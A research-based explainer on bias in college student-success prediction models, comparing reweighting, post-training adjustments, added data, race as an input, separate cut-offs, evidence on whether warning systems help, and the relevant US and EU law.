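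The number of new errors also depends on how many students have scores near the cut-off. Ionescu and colleagues use this to explain why two groups of equal size, with the same difference in log-odds, had increases of 3.6 and 5.3 points. The events in their study were much rarer than college success. In a college where most students succeed, the weights may change false positive rates more than false negative rates. The Black students whose predictions change in the cohort are more likely to fail than to succeed, and there are fewer unsuccessful students than successful ones, so each new false positive has a larger effect on the rate.

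Unlike the simulations, *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) used real people's records. It applied the same formula to the records of 19,430 patients who had given birth at a Los Angeles hospital, and predicted who would screen positive for depression. Minority patients screened positive more often than non-Hispanic White patients, and the models without weights missed a smaller share of minority patients' positive screens, by 18.4 percentage points. With the weights, the models missed a larger share of minority patients' positive screens, by 1.8 points.

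The weighted models were fairer by the usual measure. But the formula gave extra weight to White patients who screened positive, although earlier research had found that doctors more often missed depression in minority patients. A positive prediction could lead to care, so a group with a higher predicted rate stood to gain. Wong and colleagues warn that the weights could perpetuate bias against minority patients. The formula does not account for which group's errors are more harmful.

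As in the trials on student data, weighting by one characteristic can harm groups defined by another. *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* reports that weighting patients by a measure of neighborhood deprivation increased racial bias. Weighting by language created a gap between language groups where there had been little or none.

### Changing the predictions after training

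McConvey and colleagues examined how errors shift when a college cannot retrain its model and can only adjust the results. They used 168,550 records of first-semester students at a public college in Ontario. They had no access to the college's system, so they built a similar model, adjusted its scores to match real success rates and treated it as fixed. They then tested six adjustments on 42,138 students, comparing domestic with international students.

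The table shows four methods. One sets borderline predictions to success for the group it treats as disadvantaged and to failure for the other. Another uses a second model to estimate how a student's prediction would change if the student belonged to the other group, and replaces some predictions that look biased. A third gives each group its own cut-off, so that the model predicts success for about half of each. The fourth looks for a better single cut-off to apply to all students.

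| Adjustment | Domestic, false negative rate | Domestic, false positive rate | International, false negative rate | International, false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 44% | 2% | 56% |
| One new cut-off for everyone | 5% | 50% | 2% | 56% |
| Relabel borderline cases | 12% | 38% | 2% | 58% |
| Replace predictions that look biased | 8% | 44% | 1% | 77% |
| Equal rates of predicted success | 37% | 16% | 50% | 9% |

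The other two methods left these error rates almost unchanged. Before any adjustment, the model predicted success for 92 percent of international students and 76 percent of domestic students. Two methods widened this gap because McConvey and colleagues had set them up to treat the smaller group, international students, as disadvantaged.

The method that replaces predictions changed 706 predictions, all for international students. The error rates imply that about 580 of those students did not succeed. A support program using the new predictions would have dropped them from its advisers' lists. When the researchers instead treated the group with the lower rate of predicted success as disadvantaged, this method changed nothing. With the same choice, relabeling borderline cases narrowed the difference in predicted success from 16 points to 9 but raised the false positive rate for domestic students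 from 44 to 50 percent.

Equalizing predicted success would flag about half of all students. McConvey and colleagues calculate that a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have about 100 flagged students per adviser in the first weeks of term, too many for advisers to tell from the list whom to see first.

They use "fairness theatre" for adjustments that improve the figures a college monitors while leaving the burden of errors unchanged or making it worse. In their clearest example, one method reduced the gap in false negative rates between men and women from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3 by predicting success for many more students. This raised the false positive rate from 56 to 84 percent for women and from 41 to 73 percent for men, so far more struggling students of both sexes would have gone without help.

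These results do not test reweighting by race, because the college's data did not include race and all six methods adjusted predictions after training. Also, unlike Black students in the US data, international students succeeded more often than the other group. The published rates imply that about 84 percent of them succeeded, compared with 66 percent of domestic students. At those rates, the standard weights would have roughly halved international students' odds and multiplied domestic students' odds by about 1.45. The two methods that favored the smaller group worked in the opposite direction.

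McConvey and colleagues could not tell whether international students' higher predictions came from bias, selective admissions or better support, and they do not expect the exact error rates to apply elsewhere. Their most relevant finding for reweighting is that a correction can depend on an assumption about who is disadvantaged. A college that sees only the adjusted predictions may never learn what that assumption was.

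### Extra help, stigma and steering

A successful student whom the model wrongly predicts will fail can benefit, because the student may receive tutoring or advice that others do not get. According to AERA's press release, biased models could direct more resources to minority students in this way. On this view, a high false negative rate for Black students is partly an advantage, and reweighting takes it away. In the cohort, the 13 Black students who would have succeeded anyway lose tutoring that might still have improved their grades.

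The strength of this argument depends on whether the help works. McConvey and colleagues cite limited evidence that the help these systems trigger reduces dropout. They also cite criticism that a student's risk of dropping out is a poor guide to whether they need help. If the tutoring is ineffective, students wrongly predicted to fail gain little from it to offset the harm of the prediction. If it is effective, the most serious harm from the weights is that 17 Black students drop off the list and then fail.

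Flagging students may stigmatize them. Gándara warned in the press release that even a college offering extra support must be careful not to treat minority students as less likely to succeed. The evidence that a label by itself harms performance is weaker. In *Quantifying the Effects of the ‘At-Risk’ Label*, a Boston College dissertation, participants read about hypothetical students and expected such labels to affect them negatively. An experiment found no effect on participants' later performance, but the task meant to produce the effect had limitations. Stigma is therefore a reason for advisers to be careful in how they contact students, but not yet a strong reason to prefer one set of weights to another.

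Steering students into easier courses or majors could do more lasting harm. The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops Race from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) reported that Navigate, EAB software used by more than 500 schools, disproportionately labeled Black and other minority students "high risk." Experts told the outlet that this pushes Black students out of math and science. Texas A&M University said it would remove the scores from advisers' screens and asked EAB for new models. The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* reports that Asian students were three times as likely as African American students to receive STEM recommendations. Neither finding shows how many students changed their plans because of a prediction.

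Colleges disagree about whether to use predictions to suggest new fields of study to students. According to Times Higher Education's *Minority students ‘may be penalised’ by learning analytics shift*, Georgia State does this for some students and considers the objections overblown. Timothy Renick, its senior vice president for student success, pointed out that colleges have long talked to students about their choice of major. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County avoids the practice because it does not trust the tools to predict which students will do badly. It instead uses predictions to identify students at risk of failing a course and supports them within the class.

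The weights would affect students differently at these two universities. Suppose a Black biology student's real chance of success is 45 percent and the cohort's weights raise her score to 59 percent. An adviser who suggests a new major to everyone below 50 percent would no longer suggest one to her, which helps her if she wants to study biology and can still succeed in it. Under UMBC's approach, with the same cut-off, the only effect would be that she loses the extra support.

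## What else can reduce the bias?

The best remedy depends on the cause. A college with too few minority students in its training data needs records of more students. If it has too little information about each of those students, it needs to collect more. If the recorded outcomes are misleading, it should predict a different outcome. A college can also change how it uses race as an input or when setting cut-offs. In-processing, which narrowed the gaps more than reweighting did in the national study, is an option for a college that has already chosen a fairness condition.

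### More students

Colleges with few minority students can pool their records. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) describes the same approach for small school districts, which use other districts' data because they have too few past students to train an accurate model.

In the earlier learning-curve example, the false negative rates were 16.5 percent for White students and 27.5 percent for Black students. Pooling data with four identical colleges would lower these rates to 15.7 and 23.4 percent, narrowing the gap from 11 points to about 8. Further gains would require many more students, because halving the part of the error that shrinks with more data takes four times as many.

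A B in one college's chemistry course may predict graduation better than a B in another's. Before adopting a model trained on data pooled from several colleges, a college should therefore test it on its own recent students, separately for each group.

### More information about each student

Extra data can make a model more accurate without helping every group equally. *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (Yu, Lee and Kizilcec, 2021) cites an earlier study by Yu and other researchers, which compared three kinds of data on 2,093 students in ten online introductory science courses. They found that models based on what colleges know at entry tend to predict lower grades for underrepresented students.

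The researchers used three kinds of data to predict whether each student's final grade would be above the class median, so guessing would be right about half the time. The first kind was institutional data, such as test scores, high school grades, race and family income. The second was clicks in the online course system during the first half of the course. The third was a survey of study habits and confidence.

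| Data used | Accuracy | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | 61.8% | 29.9% | 46.7% |
| Clicks | 60.2% | 31.3% | 48.5% |
| Survey | 53.4% | 33.6% | 59.9% |
| Institutional and clicks | 67.0% | 31.0% | 35.1% |
| All three | 67.5% | 30.3% | 34.8% |

Adding click data to institutional data cut false positives by almost 12 points but did not reduce false negatives. Click data would therefore help an early warning system find struggling students but do little for successful students whom the model underestimates.

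The models with institutional data underestimated minority, low-income and first-generation students more often than their peers, and adding click data reduced those gaps only slightly. A model using click data alone had fairer false negative rates but overestimated women more often than men. When the researchers predicted grades over the following year instead, that model also overestimated Hispanic, Asian and first-generation students more often than their peers. A college awarding scholarships might accept these overestimates in return for fairer false negative rates, but a tutoring program would miss more of the students it is meant to help.

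Surveys have been less useful. They added little to accuracy in the same study. Yanagiura, Yano and colleagues found in *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models* that data on non-academic skills slightly improved predictions but did not make them fairer.

Click data is most promising for first-term students, for whom the Virginia models had the least information and the most bias. But EdSurge's *Can Analyzing Clicks in Digital Systems Predict Which Students Are Struggling?* (2022) reports mixed results from a comparison of click data and administrative records at Virginia's community colleges. Clicks also measure effort imperfectly, since a student who downloads the readings and studies offline produces few clicks.

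### A different outcome

*Understanding Predictive Models of Student Success with a Multiverse Analysis* (Tang, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) lists the choice of outcome among the decisions made in designing a student success model. Changing the outcome makes most sense when the recorded one partly measures something else. For example, if an audit finds biased grading, a college could predict scores on a common exam that instructors grade without seeing names. The model would no longer learn the graders' bias, but it would still learn the effects of any discrimination that lowered students' real performance.

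Changing the outcome a model predicts can introduce a new bias, so the college has to measure the gaps again. In the study of online science courses, models using the same click data overestimated Hispanic students' performance when predicting the next year's grades, but did not clearly do so when predicting the course grade.

A support program could also predict how much its help would improve each student's chances. Suppose tutoring would raise one student's chance of passing from 30 to 35 percent and another's from 55 to 75 percent. A program that prioritizes students with the lowest predicted chance of passing would tutor the first student before the second, although tutoring would raise the second student's chance by four times as much. To estimate this benefit, a college needs data on similar students who did and did not get tutoring, ideally because it offered tutoring at random.

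### Race as a predictor

Adding race as an input substantially reduced the bias in Virginia's course model. But Yu, Lee and Kizilcec found that it had almost no effect at another large US public university, where they used first-term records to predict which students would not return the following fall.

They trained models on students who entered before fall 2018 and tested them on the 14,275 residential and 6,939 online students who entered that fall. One version of each model used 58 inputs. The other left out four of them: gender, minority status (anyone not Asian or White), first-generation status, and high financial need. The table shows the results for boosted trees, converted so that returning counts as success.

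| Students | Four attributes | Accuracy | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | included | 83.9% | 10.9% | 45.9% |
| Residential | left out | 83.9% | 10.9% | 45.9% |
| Online | included | 75.8% | 17.6% | 32.7% |
| Online | left out | 75.6% | 17.7% | 32.9% |

The gaps between groups did not change significantly either, partly because the four attributes barely predicted dropout at this university, even on their own. In the residential test group, 16.8 percent of minority students dropped out, compared with 13.7 percent of other students, a much smaller difference than the racial gaps in the Virginia data.

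Yu and colleagues still recommend including the attributes, because doing so slightly lowered the predicted risk of groups with higher dropout rates. Residential minority students moved down the risk ranking by an average of 23 places, and other students moved up by 13, which are tiny shifts in a list of 14,275. In a support program, this change would give minority students slightly lower priority for help. The change may also not be due to race, since the researchers added all four attributes together.

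Other studies suggest that the effect of including sensitive attributes depends on the setting. *Should Learning Analytics Models Include Sensitive Attributes?* found slight effects at an Australian university and concluded that they depend on how closely the attribute is related to the outcome. *Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts* found that the effect of including race and gender varied with the type of model and the cut-off. A college can check the effect on its own model by fitting it with and without these attributes.

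In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) make the strongest argument for including race in the model. They argue that a preference for fairness should change how a college uses its predictions but not how it makes them. The college should fit the most accurate model it can, including race, and then set different cut-offs for different groups if it wants a more equal result. In their example, based on college admissions data, including race could improve both equity and the performance of the admitted students.

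An invented example shows how both can improve. Suppose a college will admit 50 of 100 Black applicants. Half of the applicants have high grades and low test scores, and 70 percent of them would graduate. The other half have low grades and high test scores, and 50 percent of them would graduate. Among White students, test scores predict graduation better than grades do, so a model that omits race and is fitted mostly to White students ranks the applicants with high test scores higher. If the college admits those 50, 25 graduate. A model that learned the pattern for Black students would rank the applicants with high grades higher, and 35 of those 50 would graduate.

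Adding race alone to a logistic regression would not achieve this, because it would raise or lower every Black applicant's log-odds by the same amount and leave their order relative to one another unchanged. The analyst would have to add terms that let grades and test scores count differently for each group, or use a model such as a random forest that can learn these differences without them.

This argument counts against reweighting that aims only to equalize groups, but not against weights that restore successes missing from the data. The argument also depends on the recorded outcomes being correct.

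### Separate cut-offs

When race is an input, reweighting amounts to separate cut-offs that the formula chooses. Setting cut-offs directly lets the college compare the options first.

Suppose a calibrated model gives every student in the invented cohort a score of 20, 30, 40, 60 or 80 percent. The numbers of Black students with these scores are 20, 20, 30, 70 and 60, and the numbers of White students are 20, 20, 50, 110 and 600.

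| Group | Cut-off | Predicted to succeed | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 89% | 5% | 73% |
| Black | 50% | 65% | 20% | 45% |
| Black | 37% | 80% | 9% | 66% |
| Black | 25% | 90% | 4% | 82% |

Reweighting would produce the 37 percent cut-off for Black students. Its 54 percent cut-off for White students would change nothing here. A college that wanted equal opportunity or statistical parity would come closer to either goal with a cut-off of 25 percent. A college that mainly wanted to find struggling Black students might keep the cut-off at 50 percent, where the model misses fewer of them.

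Separate cut-offs also leave the scores calibrated, so an adviser can still read 60 percent as a 60 percent chance. A college can use different cut-offs for scholarships and tutoring without refitting the model, even with a vendor's model if it has the raw scores. But like weights, cut-offs add no information about students.

If race is not an input to the model, reweighting may barely change the predictions. Separate cut-offs for each racial group can still change them as much as the college wants, because the college uses race after the model has scored the students.

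### Estimating what the records leave out

When a college cannot collect a missing variable, it could try to infer it with the hidden-variable method that Zheng and colleagues published in March 2026. The analyst first decides which inputs may legitimately affect the prediction. In the scholarship example, test scores are excluded because they depend heavily on family background. The method then removes the direct influence of the excluded inputs on the outcome. This makes the data fairer but also discards any information in the scores about a student's persistence or ability.

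The hidden variable, which affects both the outcome and some of the excluded inputs, recovers some of that information. The method estimates each student's likely value of this variable, uses those values to estimate the variable's effects, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. It then generates new training data from the finished model.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method by deleting useful variables from two US census datasets and one on criminal defendants. The method reduced their measure of discrimination by 50 to 83 percent, while the c-statistic, a measure of predictive accuracy, fell by only 0.3 to 2.6 percent. They acknowledge that the reduction in discrimination came from blocking the excluded inputs. The hidden variable preserved accuracy. They did not test the method on student data.

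The method relies on strong assumptions. The analyst has to classify the inputs correctly, and the hidden factor has to leave traces in at least two separate sets of excluded inputs. A college that excluded only one test score could not use the method. The hidden factor also has to be independent of group, so it cannot be discrimination. Zheng and colleagues checked that their estimated variable was unrelated to race and sex, but they had built it to be unrelated, so the check does not show that the real missing factor was unrelated too.

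### Does better prediction help students?

Even an accurate and fair model helps struggling students only if someone acts on its predictions and the help works. The best long-term evidence comes from schools rather than colleges. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin ran a dropout warning system for middle school students from 2012 to 2023. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues studied its predictions for about 215,000 eighth graders.

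The system sorted students well. About 97 percent of those it labeled low risk graduated from high school on time, compared with 83 percent of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70 percent of those at high risk. But its scores understated students' chances of graduating, especially for White students. Among White students with a score of about 35 percent, 80 percent graduated, the same rate as among non-White students with a score of about 60 percent. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore have helped White students before non-White students at equal risk.

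To test whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below each cut-off. These students were nearly identical except for their labels, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off would probably be an effect of the label.

| Change in label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
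| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

The system may have helped, but the data are also consistent with no effect. A fairer model that labeled 100 more struggling Black students high-risk would lead to about five more graduates if the label raises the graduation rate by about 5 percentage points, and no more if the label has no effect.

The comparison cannot detect help that schools gave equally to students on both sides of a cut-off. It also can't show which kinds of help worked, because the state did not tell schools how to act on the scores or systematically record what schools did with them. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to help students effectively after a warning.

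Randomized trials of other school warning systems have also been disappointing. Perdomo and colleagues report that one trial, with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, found a small reduction in chronic absence after a year but no effect on suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* also reports that the trial reduced course failure. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

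Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual predictions. They trained one model on all the state's data about each student and another only on facts about schools and districts. Among the 11 percent of students whom the first model scored lowest, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent for the second model. If help raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for anyone who is not almost certain to graduate, targeting either group would produce the same number of extra graduates.

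Targeting schools also allows help that students can't receive individually, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes." But this approach misses struggling students in successful schools.

The result depends on Wisconsin's severe segregation, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying it to very different places. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools produced a tenth of its dropouts. A college's failures might be similarly concentrated in a few introductory courses, but it would have to check its own failure rates. If they are, extra teaching in those courses could reach every struggling student there without a model to identify them.

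### What the law allows

US law restricts the use of race in decisions more clearly than its use in training. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money, and nearly all colleges receive it. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the race-conscious admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. Separate admissions cut-offs by race would almost certainly be unlawful too, and an admissions model that used race as an input very probably would be. The Court did not decide how these rules apply to offers of tutoring or advice, although Title VI also covers those programs.

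It is less clear whether a college may use race to calculate the weights and then leave it out of the model. The college could argue that it treats applicants with identical records the same way, but an opponent could reply that it chose the weights by race to change the racial mix of the results.

Existing cases partly support each side. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that discarded a promotion exam because of the racial pattern in its results. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld a high school's race-neutral admissions policy despite opponents' claim that the board adopted it to change the school's racial makeup. Neither case involved a predictive model. Using race only to measure a model's errors carries much less legal risk because it does not change any student's prediction.

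The European Union's 2024 AI Act classifies systems that decide admissions or evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. It allows their providers to process data on racial or ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. This could cover calculating weights or auditing errors, but it does not authorize different cut-offs by race, which EU equality law restricts.

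An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For uses such as education, they will now apply from December 2027 (The National Law Review, July 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They may not apply to a model that only flags students for an adviser, because it is debatable whether that counts as evaluating learning outcomes.
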